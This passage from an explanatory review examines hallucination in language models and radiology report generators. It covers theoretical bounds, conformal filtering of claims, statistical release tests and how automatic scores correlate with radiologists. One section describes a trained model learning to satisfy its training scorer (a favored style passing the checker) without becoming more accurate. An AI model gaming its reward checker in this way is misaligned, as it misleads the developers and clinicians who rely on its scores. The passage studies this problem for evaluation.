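An average score can also hide a complete failure on a rare finding. Suppose a test set has 990 cases of one finding and 10 of another. A model detects 900 of the common cases, with 90 false alarms, but never reports the rare finding. Its micro F1, which pools all the cases, is 0.905. If it learns to detect 9 of the 10 rare cases with no new false alarms, micro F1 rises only to 0.909, while macro F1, the average over findings, rises from 0.45 to 0.93.

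Real models show a similar gap. In the evaluation by Gundersen and colleagues, RadVLM with reinforcement learning had the highest micro F1, at 57.0. But its macro F1 was 33.4, below the 39.2 of LLaVA-Rad, an earlier model whose micro F1 was 53.3. Which model is better depends on how much rare findings matter.

### Why good predictors of text make false statements

Part of the problem comes from the starting model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown why likelihood training leads to such errors.

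Arbitrary facts are those a model cannot infer from other facts, such as the year *The Shining* was published (*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, 2026). Suppose 20% of the facts in a large training collection appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing then implies that about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source will be new. A model that predicts such text well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so most of that 20% goes to false statements.

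For a training collection of $n$ documents, their simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; M - C - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is false. $M$ is the share of training facts that appear once, $C$ is the model's miscalibration, and $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false statements the model could plausibly make. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007.

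Calibration here means that if a model writes each statement in some set with probability $z$, those statements appear in real text with an average frequency of $z$. Damani and colleagues rewarded a different kind of calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with its chance of being right. A model can be well calibrated in their sense and make few false statements, because it can say that it is unsure.

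The bound also assumes that:

- the model writes without a prompt
- each training document contains at most one fact, and all of these facts are true
- after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true (other versions of the bound relax this)
- false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

The last assumption is stricter than it sounds. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. At 99% confidence, the third term of the bound is therefore $300/364 = 0.82$, which makes the bound uninformative for birthdays. At 50% confidence, the term is only 0.016 and the bound is useful. Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general bound whose corresponding term is only $|F|/|H|$, or about 0.003 for birthdays. Their version also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers.

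Experiments support the general pattern but not exact predictions. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to turn the bound into an equation and found that its coefficients varied widely with the model and the data. Researchers also need the true distribution of facts to measure miscalibration, and they rarely know it outside artificial settings.

Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make false statements inevitable. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, and it gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in training. Even where it does apply, a model can make fewer false statements by being less calibrated. If $M$ is 20% and training lowers the share of false statements to 5%, miscalibration must be at least about 15%, ignoring the small terms. Reinforcement learning can produce such a model because it rewards true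 statements instead of accurate imitation of the training text.

The simplest way for a model to avoid false statements is to always answer "I don't know." *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore argues that the real question is how many inputs a system can answer without ever being wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers considerably without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

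Retrieval gives the model a source to consult. Kalai and Vempala point out that a database of facts can help even if it contains only the training data. When a text must agree with a given document, a system can also compare the two and discard the text if it contradicts the document. Their bound therefore has little relevance to summaries, or to radiology reports, where the evidence is in the image.

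Another group of results, from the theory of computation, shows that no computable model can answer every possible question correctly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that the probability of a false statement can still be made as small as desired, given enough good data and a suitable algorithm. The impossibility results alone therefore cannot explain the error rates of current models, though the proof doesn't show that anyone could collect the data it requires.

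### Filtering claims to reach a chosen error rate

Training makes errors less common but doesn't set a limit on them. A filter applied after generation can set one, under certain assumptions. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) describe such a filter in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those that score below a statistically chosen threshold.

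One of their confidence scores for a claim is the number of other sampled answers, out of five, that contain the same claim. Suppose an answer has four claims that score 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the one that scores 3 is false. Any threshold above 3 removes the false claim, along with the true claim that scored 1. The answer's safe threshold is the lowest one that leaves only true claims.

The developer finds the safe thresholds of $n$ answers whose claims people have checked, and sorts them from lowest to highest. To allow an error in at most a share $\alpha$ of new answers, the filter uses the threshold at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 50 checked answers and $\alpha = 0.2$, this is the 41st. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 50, its safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher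 than the 41st is $41/51$, or 80.4%. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof requires no assumptions about the language model or the quality of the confidence scores. Bad scores only make the filter delete more. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 checked answers, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4, checking by hand its answers to 50 inputs from each of three collections. Only about a quarter of the biographies were free of errors before filtering. The filter raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, it deleted his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but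 kept the outline of his career.

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so a system with a 90% guarantee could be right on 95% of common questions and 45% of rare ones, if the rare ones make up a tenth of the total. It is also an average over possible sets of checked answers. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 cases in half, the share of correct answers in the test half varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because the halves were small. The guarantee no longer holds if users ask different kinds of questions. An empty answer also counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that anything useful remains.

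The filter works well alongside reinforcement learning because it treats the generator as a black box. It has less to delete when the generator is more accurate, but each newly trained version of the generator needs a new set of checked answers, because training can change how its confidence scores relate to the truth.

Mohri and Hashimoto judge each claim separately, but in a chain of reasoning, deleting one step can leave a later step without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning by also requiring the remaining steps to make sense together.

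In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that returns several candidate radiology reports and guarantees a chosen probability that at least one is acceptable. They set the thresholds with CheXbert labels, counting a report as acceptable if its F1 was at least 0.4, and aimed for a 70% chance of including an acceptable report. Radiologists then judged the reports.

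SCOPE-Gen, one of the procedures, produced sets that contained an acceptable report 67% or 68% of the time, depending on the settings. The target was 70%, but the test had only 97 cases, so a shortfall of two or three points could easily be chance. The larger problem is that a radiologist would have to read about five reports per set for a two-in-three chance that one was acceptable. Another procedure, CLM, reached 75% or 76%, but only by returning nearly all of the ten available reports. When the researchers raised the CheXbert cutoff to 0.6, neither procedure could produce a valid set for the 70% target.

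### Testing a trained model before release

A guarantee can also cover the trained model as a whole. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) describe a method that releases a model only if it passes a statistical test. They used it to limit harmful answers, but the reasoning would also apply to false ones.

The method divides the prompts into two sets. On the first, it trains the model with REINFORCE and a leave-one-out baseline, using a reward for helpfulness and a penalty based on a learned measure of harm, called the cost. The penalty takes account of how much the cost varies as well as its average, and is deliberately pessimistic so that the model is more likely to pass the test. The trained model then answers the $m$ prompts in the second set. If $\bar c$ is their average cost above the permitted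 level and $s$ is the standard deviation, the method computes

$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence. It releases the model if $U$ is at most 0, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. An unsafe model can pass only if $U$ falls below its true average cost. This happens with probability at most $\delta$, so the method releases an unsafe model with probability at most $\delta$.

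For factuality, the cost could be 1 for an answer with a serious error and 0 for any other, with a permitted rate of 10%. If 8% of the answers to 1,000 test prompts have a serious error, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 9.4% and the model passes. With the same observed error rate on 200 prompts, the limit is 11.2% and the model fails.

The proof assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test and that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation in large tests. In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, Chittepu and colleagues never obtained an unsafe model. By the same arithmetic as for clean test cases, we can only conclude from 30 successes that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, which is just enough to support the 10% limit.

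The guarantee applies to the average cost, so it permits some very bad answers. The learned cost can be negative, so one answer with a cost of 9 and nine with a cost of −1 average to zero, which meets a limit of zero. Training and testing several models also weakens the guarantee. If a developer trains 10 unsafe models and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

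### Testing with the scorer used in training

Chittepu and colleagues use the same learned cost model in training and in the final test. That test can therefore show whether the trained model still gets low costs on new prompts, but not whether it has learned to write harmful answers that the cost model misses.

In the earlier example of a checker that favors a textbook style, training raised the pass rate from 62% to 77%, although 60% of the texts were true in both styles. A test with the same checker on 10,000 new inputs would put the pass rate within about 0.8 points of 77%, but it would not show that 40% of the texts were false.

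Correcting for the checker's known error rates doesn't necessarily help, because those rates can change when training changes the style of the texts. If a checker passes true texts at rate $t$ and false ones at rate $f$, a pass rate of $a$ implies that a share $(a-f)/(t-f)$ of the texts are true. Before training, $t$ was 0.9 and $f$ was 0.2, so a pass rate of 0.77 would imply that 81% of the texts were true. For the textbook style that training favored, $t$ was 0.95 and $f$ was 0.5, which gives the correct share of 60%. The developer therefore has to measure the checker's error rates again, by hand, on texts from the trained model.

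A different scorer is cheaper than human checking but may share some of the first scorer's mistakes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who used one for their final tests, name the lack of human validation as a limitation and attribute it to cost. At their estimate of \$4 per answer, though, checking 300 answers from the finished model would have cost only about \$1,200.

### How well automatic scores match radiologists

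Kontogeorgis and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on whether clinical scores measure what matters. Radiologists checked 970 generated reports, ten for each of 97 examinations, against the images. A report was acceptable if everything it said about the clinically relevant findings was correct, even if it had minor omissions. The radiologists accepted 39.4%.

The researchers then averaged over the ten reports for each examination and calculated the correlation between the automatic scores and the radiologists' judgments. Every score in this table has also been used as a reward or part of one. RadCliQ is reversed so that higher is better.

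| Score | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| RadCliQ | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| RaTE | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.13 | −0.34 to 0.09 |

GREEN did best, probably because it is meant to count only clinically significant errors. CheXbert F1, which gives equal weight to a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change, showed no sign of agreement. BERTScore was not designed for medicine, yet it did at least as well as RadGraph, which is consistent with its good results as a reward in the experiments by Gundersen and colleagues.

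Even a correlation of 0.70 may overstate how useful a score is for training, because the correlation is calculated across different images, while GRPO compares reports on the same image. A score could reach 0.70 by being high for easy examinations and low for hard ones, while ranking the ten reports on each image no better than chance. The study also covers one model and one public collection. Its 97 examinations are not a random sample, because the radiologists reviewed as many cases as they had time for.

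The radiologists also judged the human-written reference reports and rejected 30 of the 97. By this standard, a model that reproduced every reference would earn the maximum reward and still write an unacceptable report 31% of the time.

### Expert readings and clinical use

Liu and colleagues at Microsoft carried out the largest recent evaluation described here of a report generator trained with reinforcement learning, UniRG-CXR. Four radiologists from the United States, Canada and India, with 5 to 10 years of experience, spent three months on it.

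The radiologists found an average of 1.17 significant errors per report for UniRG-CXR and 1.47 for GPT-5, counting both false findings and omissions. UniRG-CXR's lead nearly disappears when minor errors are included, with averages of 2.49 and 2.58. If significant errors were spread at random, only about 31% of UniRG-CXR's reports would have none. The test reports came from CheXpert Plus, which also supplied training data, so these ratings don't show how the model would do at a new hospital.

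An automatic count gives a similar result. According to CheXprompt, 14.8% of UniRG-CXR's reports had four or more errors, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma. But CheXprompt was part of UniRG-CXR's training reward, so this comparison probably makes UniRG-CXR look better than it is.

Liu and colleagues also report similar performance across groups defined by sex, age and race. But the CheXpert Plus test set they describe has only 200 examinations, so some groups must be small. Even if the model made no serious errors in a group of 20 patients, its true rate of serious errors for that group could be as high as 14%.

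The blind evaluation of ARIVE, with one reader and 100 cases, was too small to measure rare but dangerous mistakes.

Microsoft's *UniRG* page describes UniRG-CXR as a research prototype that is "not validated for clinical use". Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that radiologists would have to oversee and validate its reports. In their evaluation, readers saw each report as a draft beside the current and previous X-rays, much as a radiologist might at work. But the readers' task was to find errors, so the results cannot show how many errors a busy radiologist would miss before signing the report.
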